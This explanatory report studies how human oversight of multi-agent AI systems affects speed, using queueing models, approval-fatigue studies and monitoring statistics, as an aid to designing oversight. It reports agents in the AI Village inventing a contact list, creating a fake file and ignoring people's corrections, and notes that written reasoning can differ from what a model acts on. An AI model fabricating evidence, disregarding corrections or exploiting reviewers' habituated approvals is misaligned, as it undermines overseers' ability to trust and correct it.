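# Human oversight of multi-agent AI systems and its effect on decision speed

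## What the overseer of many AI agents sees and decides

Human oversight of a multi-agent AI system means following the work of a group of AI programs that act on people's behalf, and approving, correcting, stopping or reversing what they do. The person who does this is the overseer. The programs write software, process documents and answer customers' questions, and together they produce activity faster than one person can read it, so the overseer has to choose what to look at. That choice affects speed as well as safety, because a program that needs permission waits until a person gives it. Decision latency is the time between when an action could happen and when it does, including any wait for review.

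### A team of coding agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model running in a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to it. A developer can also build an approval gate into the harness, where the agent must wait for a person's permission.

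Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to replace its payment software. She gives the job to an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that divides work among other agents and collects their results. It starts four workers, one each for the checkout page, refunds, the database and the tests. A worker makes a tool call each time it opens a file, edits a line or runs a test. Its trace consists of its tool calls, their results and the reasoning it writes. If there were just one worker and it made 25 tool calls, the engineer could read the whole trace in a few minutes and know fairly well what happened.

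Reid and colleagues report that commercial coding products already start workers in this way, but that the companies they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose anywhere else. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, lists orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines as one of nine kinds of work people do with it.

An overseer has more work to review when there are more agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open-ended AI safety problem. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings through a common forum. If all nine ran throughout, the project took about 89 hours, and each hour produced nine hours of agent activity for anyone who wanted to check it. The approach is attractive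 because the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

The other difficulty is the handoffs, where one agent passes work or information to another. Suppose the database worker converts the shop's price column from dollars to cents. It tells the checkout worker but not the refunds worker, whose code still treats the numbers as dollars. A customer who paid $20 now gets $2,000 back. The database worker's trace shows a sensible conversion, and the refunds worker's trace shows sensible code for the column as it used to be. The engineer finds the mistake only if she compares the two traces. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor called "distributed multi-agent state", meaning that context and reasoning are split across several agents' records and no single record contains all of it.

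Sometimes the agents exchange no messages. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, Claude Sonnet, searched for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a human ended it.

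Even a complete set of traces gives a limited view of the work, because the reasoning a model writes down can differ from the strategy it acts on. Reid and colleagues still rate these written traces among the best monitoring tools available. Keeping them also costs money. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, storage and processing become impractical. The data is also held by several firms that do not share it.

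### Before, during or after the action

An overseer can approve an action beforehand, watch it with the power to veto, or review it afterwards.

With approval beforehand, also known as management by consent, the agent acts only after a person agrees. The engineer might require it for any command that changes the shop's live database. The agent then has to wait for approval each time, even when the command turns out to be harmless.

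With a veto, or management by exception, the agent goes ahead unless a person objects, so nobody waits for approval. But the veto works only if the overseer is watching the right agent and can react before the command finishes. With four agents running, she is probably watching a different one when a veto is needed, and a database command may finish in under a second.

In review afterwards, the overseer checks the agents' work only once it is finished. The engineer reads the finished code and keeps it, sends it back or restores the old version. This works well for code, because version-control software keeps the earlier copies, but poorly for refunds, because the $2,000 has left the shop's account by the time the overseer reads about it.

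One job can mix all of these, with different rules for different actions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe delegated authority as ranging from recommending an action, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly. They analyze the configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), which consists of the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority. This division matters for speed because approval gates belong to the harness, so the same model doing the same job can interrupt a person twenty times under one configuration and five times under another. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the delegator from the operator who approves or takes over on the delegator's behalf, and they warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

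Engineers studied the arrangement long before language models. They called it supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and steps in when needed. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes software built to help one person monitor a team. One team had hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles in Army small-unit operations, and another had a handful of robots. The software compared incoming reports with the team's plan, estimated how valuable each alert would be to the user and held back those of low value, so the person could do other things between alerts. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. Wilkins and colleagues contrast this with a study of a paediatric intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false.

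The Army result applies only partly to coding agents. The Army software could check events against the expected outcomes in a shared plan. A language-model agent revises its plan as it works, so there is less of a fixed standard for deciding which events deserve an alert.

### Volume and granularity

Two properties of the stream that reaches the overseer matter throughout. Volume is the number of items she must read or decide per unit of time. Granularity is the size of the unit she gets for review: a single action, a plan, a finished result or a summary of the whole system. For the payment job, with four workers making 25 tool calls each, the options look like this:

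| Unit for review | What the engineer reads | Items in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | The command that converts the price column to cents | 100 |
| Plan | The refunds worker's list of intended steps | 4 |
| Finished result | The refunds worker's complete code change, with test results | 4 |
| Summary of the whole system | "Payment software replaced; all tests pass" | 1 |

The engineer can miss the cents error at every level, though for different reasons. An engineer who reviews 100 single actions has to connect a database command with a line of refund code that may come forty items later. A plan helps if it mentions the unit of currency. The finished code looks right to anyone who does not know about the conversion. The one-line summary can be true if the worker that wrote the tests also treated the amounts as dollars.

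*Automated agent triage with Agent Tracing and Claude Routines*, the software company Sentry's account of its own product, reproduces a morning report on one day's work by an agent that diagnoses software errors. In a few paragraphs, the report covers about 11,000 tool calls in roughly 445 to 551 conversations. It notes tool errors in 83 of 400 sampled conversations, adds that the agent corrected most of these errors by retrying, and finds no problem with the quality of the agent's verdicts. The finding about verdicts rests on spot checks of "several conversations". A team member who reads only the report relies on a language model's choice of what to sample.

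An overseer may also see far fewer cases than the number of actions the agents take. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, as both Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported. Most of them presumably worked for different people on unrelated jobs. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran, usually within seconds. Over the month it analysed more than a billion agent decisions, some 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system examined activity afterwards and, as Mint reports, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, while about 50 cases a week went to people.

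At Anthropic, software oversees agents' actions both before and after they happen, and a person sees one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system flags. These are the company's own numbers. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents seldom attempted anything harmful, or that the monitor missed many of their harmful attempts.

### Where the elapsed time goes

Sending a decision from an agent or an automated check to a person is an escalation. If a job stops at every escalation, its total time is

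T = N × a + E × (q + c + j) + R

where N is the number of actions and a the time each takes, E is the number of escalated actions, and R is rework, the time spent undoing and repeating what went wrong. Each escalation has three parts. The request waits in a queue until the overseer reaches it (q). She then recovers the context, which means finding out which worker is asking, what it was doing and why (c). Last comes the judgement itself (j).

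A job of 100 actions at 3 seconds each takes 5 minutes without interruptions or rework. If the harness escalates 20 of the actions to a person and each escalation takes 90 seconds, as long as 30 ordinary actions, the escalations add 30 minutes and the job takes 35. With 5 escalations, it takes 12.5 minutes.

Faster agents hardly shorten the job in the 20-escalation case. It still takes 1,950 seconds if the time per action is halved, and 1,800 if the agents are instantaneous. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* invokes the same law and reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

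The 90 seconds are an assumption, but others have measured how long agents work between contacts with a person. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports that Claude Code works for a median of around 45 seconds without human intervention. An overseer who took 90 seconds to answer would keep the agent waiting about twice as long as it had typically been working. The longest stretches grew, however, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

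Running the agents in parallel saves less time than one might hope, because one person still has to review every request. If the four workers run side by side, and one can continue while another waits, the agents' share falls from 300 seconds to 75. Suppose that, of the 90 seconds per request, 40 are spent in the queue and 50 on the overseer's own reading and judging. Twenty requests then still take 1,000 seconds of her attention, so the job cannot finish sooner than that. The length of the queue depends on how fast requests arrive compared with how fast she can answer them.

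Rework can cancel the time saved by reviewing fewer actions. Cutting escalations from 20 to 5 saves 1,350 seconds if the 15 unreviewed actions were sound. If one of them contains an error that review would have caught and that takes an hour to repair, the job runs 2,250 seconds longer than it would have with all 20 reviews. Counting only time, fewer reviews are faster on average as long as the chance of such an error is below 37.5%. That threshold leaves out the harm itself, such as the $2,000 refunds, and an hour is a low estimate for a mistake that has spread. The search for the nonexistent contact list, for example, took more than 32 agent-hours.

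An overseer with more requests than she can read has three broad options. She can keep approving each action, taking 90 seconds over each, or less as approval fatigue sets in and she gives each request less attention. She can take back decisions she had delegated to the agents, such as how the refunds worker handles the database. Or she can slow the system down. Reid and colleagues include a deliberate slowdown among their controls. An organisation sets the maximum load that a reviewer can sustain, and when requests exceed it, the system adds delay or pauses low-priority agents unless more reviewers are available.

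## How review requests turn into waiting time

An agent that needs an answer from its human overseer often waits much longer than she takes to answer, because she is busy with another agent. The wait depends on how many agents share the overseer, how long each one runs before it needs her again, and how long she spends on each request. Rough averages for these are enough to estimate how many agents one overseer can handle and how long they will wait.

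### How many agents one person can serve

Suppose the engineer at the online shop has agents that each run for 10 minutes before they need her, and that each request takes her 1 minute, including the time to recall what that agent was doing. While one agent runs unattended, she has 10 minutes for the others, which is enough to serve ten of them once. With the first agent, that makes eleven. Researchers who study people controlling several robots call this number fan-out:

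fan-out = 1 + Z / S

Here Z is the average time an agent runs unattended and S is the average time each interaction takes. If switching between agents adds a minute to each interaction, S doubles and fan-out drops from 11 to 6. Fan-out also drops to 6 if agents run unattended for an average of 5 minutes instead of 10.

Eleven is the maximum, and she reaches it only if each agent stops exactly when she finishes with the one before. In practice, two agents will sometimes stop in the same minute, so one of them waits. At other times no agent has a question, and she can't use that time to answer later questions in advance.

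### The queue in front of the overseer

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait when requests come at irregular times. The version that fits here is the finite-source queue, in which a fixed number of agents share one overseer and each agent that asks for something stops until it has an answer. Let N be the number of agents (not actions, as in the earlier formula for a single job). Then

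R(N) = S × (1 + Q(N − 1))

X(N) = N / (Z + R(N))

Q(N) = X(N) × R(N)

R(N) is the average time from request to answer, X(N) is the number of requests the overseer answers per minute, and Q(N) is the average number of requests waiting or under review.

The first equation holds because an agent that asks for review finds, on average, the line that the other N − 1 agents would produce on their own. Each request ahead of it takes S minutes, and so does its own. In the second, each agent takes Z + R(N) minutes to complete one round of running and waiting. The third is Little's law, by which the average number of items in a waiting line equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the time each spends there.

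The calculation begins with no agents, so Q(0) = 0, and adds them one at a time. With Z = 10 and S = 1, a single agent gets its answer in 1 minute and the engineer is busy for 1 minute in every 11. When a second agent asks, there is a 9% chance that she is already busy with the first, so its average goes up to 1.09 minutes. Carrying on in the same way gives these results:

| Agents | Minutes from request to answer | Share of the engineer's time spent reviewing | Agents running at any moment |
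|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 11 | 3.1 | 84% | 8.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | almost 100% | 10.0 |

With 11 agents, the number suggested by fan-out, a request takes 3.1 minutes, about two thirds of it in the queue. The engineer is still free 16% of the time, but only when no requests are waiting. Going from 11 agents to 20 adds an average of only 1.6 running agents. Beyond 20 agents, she answers one request a minute without a break, so each further agent adds about a minute to every request's wait.

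The engineer can shorten the line in several ways. If the 20 agents ask half as often, once every 20 minutes, the average time to get an answer falls from 10 minutes to about 3.8, and nearly 17 agents are running at any moment. If a colleague takes over ten of the agents instead, the average falls to 2.7 minutes. Halving her review time to 30 seconds reduces it the most, to 1.9 minutes, but the easiest way to do that is to read less, and the equations don't account for the mistakes that could result.

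The figures are long-run averages that depend on several assumptions. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. With a mean of 1 minute, about 63% of reviews finish within a minute and 5% take more than three. The engineer is always available, notices every request immediately, and answers requests in the order they arrive. Her average review time is also assumed to be the same for the fortieth request as for the first, which is doubtful because of approval fatigue. The agents send requests independently, and none needs another agent's result to continue. The times between requests can follow any pattern, because only their average affects the result.

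### How often deployed agents stop

Many of the systems that companies have deployed run for less than ten minutes between requests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 in that group who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent runs for at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than 5. If a step takes 3 seconds, as in the payment example, ten steps take half a minute. With a 1-minute review, the fan-out is then 1.5, so one person could barely keep up with two such agents.

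Most of these agents probably don't queue for a shared overseer, though. More than nine in ten serve people rather than other software, so the person who intervenes will often be the user who asked for the work and is already waiting for it. The interviewed teams deliberately kept runs short, citing complex problems, the agents' unpredictable planning, and latency.

Many of these teams can also tolerate delay. Among the 53 respondents who said what delay they could tolerate, 66% allow a response time of minutes or longer, including the 17% who set no limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have agents that can work in the background, and some of them process requests in hourly or overnight batches. One prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, and a 10-minute wait for review does no harm if nobody reads the result until morning. The other five teams need responses in real time. Two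 of them run voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation, so even the 1-minute review would be too slow.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and found many respondents through their professional networks and events. They warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates. Since then, coding agents in particular have been running for longer.

Two systems with similar accuracy can still differ in how often they need human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from a study called READY, in which two systems were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other of 29.6%. If every task took 3 minutes, the first system would need a reviewer about every 7.7 minutes and the second about every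 10.1. With 1-minute reviews, the fan-out would be 8.7 for the first system and 11.1 for the second.

### What people do while agents run

With a single agent in the example, the engineer is free for 10 minutes out of every 11. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about how they spend such time in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Nearly all used agents several times a day. They described waits from 15 seconds to several minutes and found it hard to predict how long a run would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

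Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent work in order to catch mistakes. One of them stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow and felt they were wasting their time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven picked up a phone or opened social media, where some stayed longer than they had meant to. One participant said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite looking out for it.

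Agents wait longer when the overseer doesn't notice their requests at once. If an agent runs for 10 minutes and then needs a 1-minute review, it works 10 of every 11 minutes, or 91% of the time. If the engineer takes 2 minutes to notice each request, the agent works only 10 of every 13 minutes, or 77% of the time, even though each review still takes her 1 minute. This delay doesn't come from a queue, so it would occur even if she oversaw only one agent.

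Pu and colleagues built a side chat called Sidecar, which reads the main agent's trace and lists the agent's decisions that the user may want to review. In a test, the 16 participants spent less time away from the task during waits and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the main agent was doing. Keeping people at the screen can help them answer sooner, but a tool that does this also gives them more to read.

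Many developers fill the wait by starting another agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers about this habit for *ParallelPilot*. Participants most commonly ran three sessions at once, and most had peaked at between three and eight, though one had handed small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. They usually started running several agents because they were waiting for a single one, but the free time disappeared quickly. One participant who ran five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

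All 14 reported that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They often found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. The signals they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which need an immediate response. Several had forgotten what they had asked an agent to do by the time they got back to it, which also adds to S.

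Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to address both problems. Before work starts, it identifies tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes an order for them. During the work, it logs each session. A dashboard marks agents that have finished, got stuck or asked a question, and a button takes the developer to the right terminal.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone, and had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small written requests for a feature or a fix). The order and the pairing of tool and application varied between participants.

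| Measure | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for control. Participants' ratings of whether their interventions had redirected the agents also rose only slightly, from 3.94 to 4.13. A sample of 16 could have missed a modest improvement, but the interviews suggest there wasn't one. Some participants said that tracking the agents by hand had helped them remember the details of each agent's work. With the dashboard doing the tracking, they found out sooner that an agent needed help but knew less about what it had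 been doing.

The gain in speed probably overstates what a team would see in ordinary work. Neither condition required participants to review code or merge changes, so the experiment left out much of the judgement that makes up S. ParallelPilot reduces the time a developer takes to notice a request and find her place again. If she then spends five minutes reading the code, the time saved is a smaller part of the total. The experiment also tested planning, logging and the dashboard as one package, so it can't show which of them produced the improvement.

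### When work continues without the reviewer

In the finite-source queue, a slow overseer also slows the arrival of new requests, because an agent can't make another request while it waits. Code review often lacks this limit, because a developer can start the next change while the first waits for review. If 70 changes arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 60, the backlog grows by 10 a day for as long as those rates hold.

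*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company in this position. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they become part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

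Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers, so the total volume was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median size of a pull request also rose from 35 lines to 61, so each one presumably took longer to read properly.

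The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved silently roughly doubled. That looks more like a shortage of time than an improvement in the code, although a reviewer may also approve a change silently after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong.

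The average review time of developers' pull requests still rose by roughly 12% after they adopted AI tools. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company had labelled as AI-authored took longer to merge.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not increase, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-authored change. But these coarse measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. The study gives good evidence that the bottleneck moved to review, but much weaker evidence that lighter review was harmless.

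Adding an automated reviewer may not make it easier for human reviewers to keep up, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers credit AI review with improving quality and speed, but in its survey, using AI review was not correlated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. This result can hide a benefit, because the teams with the longest backlogs have the most reason to adopt the tool. Alternatively, reviewers may save time on small mistakes and then spend it reading the automated comments.

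### When the requests arrive together

Average rates are a poor guide to waiting time when every agent has the same problem at once. If the engineer's 11 agents all stop in the same minute, perhaps because the test server has gone down, and she spends a minute on each, the last answer comes after 11 minutes and the average answer after 6, almost double the 3.1 minutes in the table. This can happen even if she had nothing to do just before.

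The same thing happened on a much larger scale to the self-driving taxi company Waymo in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A power failure that at one point affected 130,000 customers put out traffic lights at major intersections, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Like language-model agents, the cars run unattended and sometimes send requests for confirmation.

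Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and may occasionally request a check that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and these occasional requests added up to a concentrated spike across the fleet, which created a backlog. Waymo says the delayed responses in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

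A system that works well on an ordinary day can fail like this because requests with a common cause aren't independent. On most days, a dark signal is a local fault that affects a few cars, so few people are needed to answer the requests. During the blackout, the same rule applied at hundreds of crossings at once. Staffing for the average would not have helped, and most of the reviewers needed for the peak would be idle for most of the year.

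Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. Parked cars send no requests, so this shortened the line, but it also stopped the service. Afterwards the company began to update its cars with more context about region-wide power failures. That could reduce requests in the next blackout, because a single fact about the power supply would resolve a question that had been generating separate requests from each car.

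The order of the answers also mattered. According to a commentary by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require freeing particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may not reveal which cars those are. The engineer could have the same trouble with her payment job. If the database worker is waiting for permission to change the price column and the other three workers can't continue without the new column, its request should go first, even if it was the last to arrive.

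## What happens when people must approve every action

If the engineer had to approve all 100 actions in the payment job and spent 90 seconds on each, the job would take more than two and a half hours. In practice she speeds up, and at 5 seconds per request the job takes about 13 minutes. She saves that time mostly by no longer checking the actions, because nobody can work out in 5 seconds what an unfamiliar database command will do.

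### How approving becomes a habit

Suppose the first request is for permission to run the tests. The engineer reads the command, works out what it will do and approves it, and nothing goes wrong. The next 30 requests are much the same, for permission to list the files in a folder, install a library or run the tests again. Reading each one takes time and helps only if a command is harmful, which none has been so far. So she begins to skim, approving a command once she recognises its first word or two. This works as long as familiar-looking commands are safe. After a while she approves each request as soon as the prompt appears, without reading the command.

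People who must approve every action may start approving requests out of habit. Suppose an agent asks to run a command that converts a price column to cents, which will cause wrong refunds. The request appears in the same box as the tests the reviewer has already approved a dozen times. She can approve it with one key, but to refuse, she has to explain what is wrong and wait while the agent tries something else. If she approves it, she discovers the mistake only when the wrong refunds go out, perhaps days later. She may never connect them with her approval, so even an expensive mistake may not break the habit.

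The term "approval fatigue" is slightly misleading, because a well-rested person can do the same thing. The engineer has learned that nearly all the prompts are harmless.

Some approval prompts give users little reason to read closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Users therefore learn hardly more from studying the prompt for a minute than from glancing at it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a few products ask users to allow an action without giving any context.

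### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

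A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is inattentive. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. An attentive reviewer who refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless ones because she wants the work done another way, approves 97%. An inattentive reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but he stops only 0.3 harmful requests on average, and about three times in four he misses all 10. A reviewer who refused only the harmful requests would approve 99%, and so would look more careless than either of them if judged by approval rate alone.

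The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may be reading less, or the agents may be proposing fewer bad commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to disagree with it, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. To find out whether people are paying attention, an experimenter has to know which requests are harmful, which is easiest if the experimenter plants them.

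### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

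Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

The decline fits the account of habit above, but it explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. If everyone had refused at the early rate, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and roughly 870 people would still have approved the command. Some may have brought the habit from years of clicking through other prompts. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may have seen it and not cared what happened to a test machine. Anthropic reports no comparison group that judged the same commands one at a time and without hurry, which would have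 shown how many testers could recognise the danger when they looked.

The drop from 17% to 5% is also less reliable than the overall figure. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", and doesn't state whether it chose the position at random. If it didn't, and the swap came after about an hour, testers who approved each prompt in a second would have seen more prompts by then than testers who read them. The group that had seen more than 50 prompts would then include a larger share of these fast approvers, and the refusal rate would fall with the number of prompts even if no individual had become less careful. Random placement would remove most of this problem. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group, but since the overall rate of 13.6% is much nearer to 17% than to 5%, probably fewer than a third of the testers saw the command that late.

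The setting could have lowered or raised the number of refusals. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone who knows a project well is more likely to notice a command that doesn't belong in it. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a low figure, because it published the experiment when announcing that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default on several of its plans. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them safe. He would like more independent confirmation of the company's claims, though his doubts are mainly about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

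Even allowing for all this, approval prompts don't seem to be a dependable safeguard. If developers working on their own code rejected dangerous commands at three times the 13.6% rate, they would still approve most of them. But the result applies to people clicking through prompts in the usual way. In its earlier post, Anthropic warned that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

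### Turning the prompts off

Many users turn off some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover every command that starts Python or another programming language. Since an agent can write nearly any operation as a Python script, such a rule lets it do almost anything without approval.

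Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These decisions are very different, since a developer who turns off prompts for the test command gives up much less oversight than one who turns off every prompt. The share of interactive sessions that start in the bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure of how often people work without approvals.

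Users write rules for the commands they would always approve, so the prompts that remain should include a larger share of doubtful ones. People approve 97% of these remaining prompts, which makes it somewhat more plausible that they are approving carelessly, although the prompts could still be overwhelmingly harmless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that faults in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge (some reports had both faults). Some users knowingly took the risk of turning off prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. A strict approval rule can therefore lead to less oversight than a lenient one. An engineer whose harness asked about 5 commands instead of 100 might never look for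 the setting that turns the prompts off. These reports can't show how often turning off prompts ends badly, since nobody files a report when it goes well.

### Careful people approve without looking too

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They asked how often users approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% often approved at least one type this way. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet and outside tools, at 36%. They found little connection between care in one part of the job and care in the other, which suggests that carelessness alone may not explain these approvals.

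Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. So a developer may review the finished code carefully after approving the commands that produced it with little scrutiny. The code can look fine even if one of those commands deleted a customer database or sent a password to an outside server.

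Developers who knew about the dangers tended to review less closely. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents asked for approval.

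However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions, including destructive commands and changes to production systems, without checking them closely. All of these answers are self-reports from people who volunteered through social media or a paid research platform, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that reviewing code was not linked to reviewing actions.

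### Code reviewers over seven months

The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show attention declining. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The data include 11,429 reviews. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

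The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of the agents' work, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu, Jia and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern better than a justified increase in trust.

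The drop in comments is weaker evidence than the study suggests, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure whether their code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found that the comments people still wrote were about as long, as varied in vocabulary and as technically specific at the end as at the beginning. People who had stopped thinking about the code would probably have written vaguer comments.

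Decisions took longer even as reviewers approved more readily. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, most likely because requests spent longer in a backlog. Even at the end, these reviewers approved well under half of the pull requests they saw, compared with 97% for single commands. A pull request contains more to question than a single command, and reviewers commonly respond to one with a comment.

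### A simulated reviewer who wears out

If attention falls with every request, asking a person about more actions can let more harmful ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how this could happen in a simulation. The reviewer's reliability r, the probability that she catches a dangerous action when it reaches her, is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here load is the number of reviews she has done so far, and C is the number she can do before her attention starts to slip. With C = 25, she catches everything in her first 25 reviews. Each later review lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, so it is 0.5 at the 50th review and 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays.

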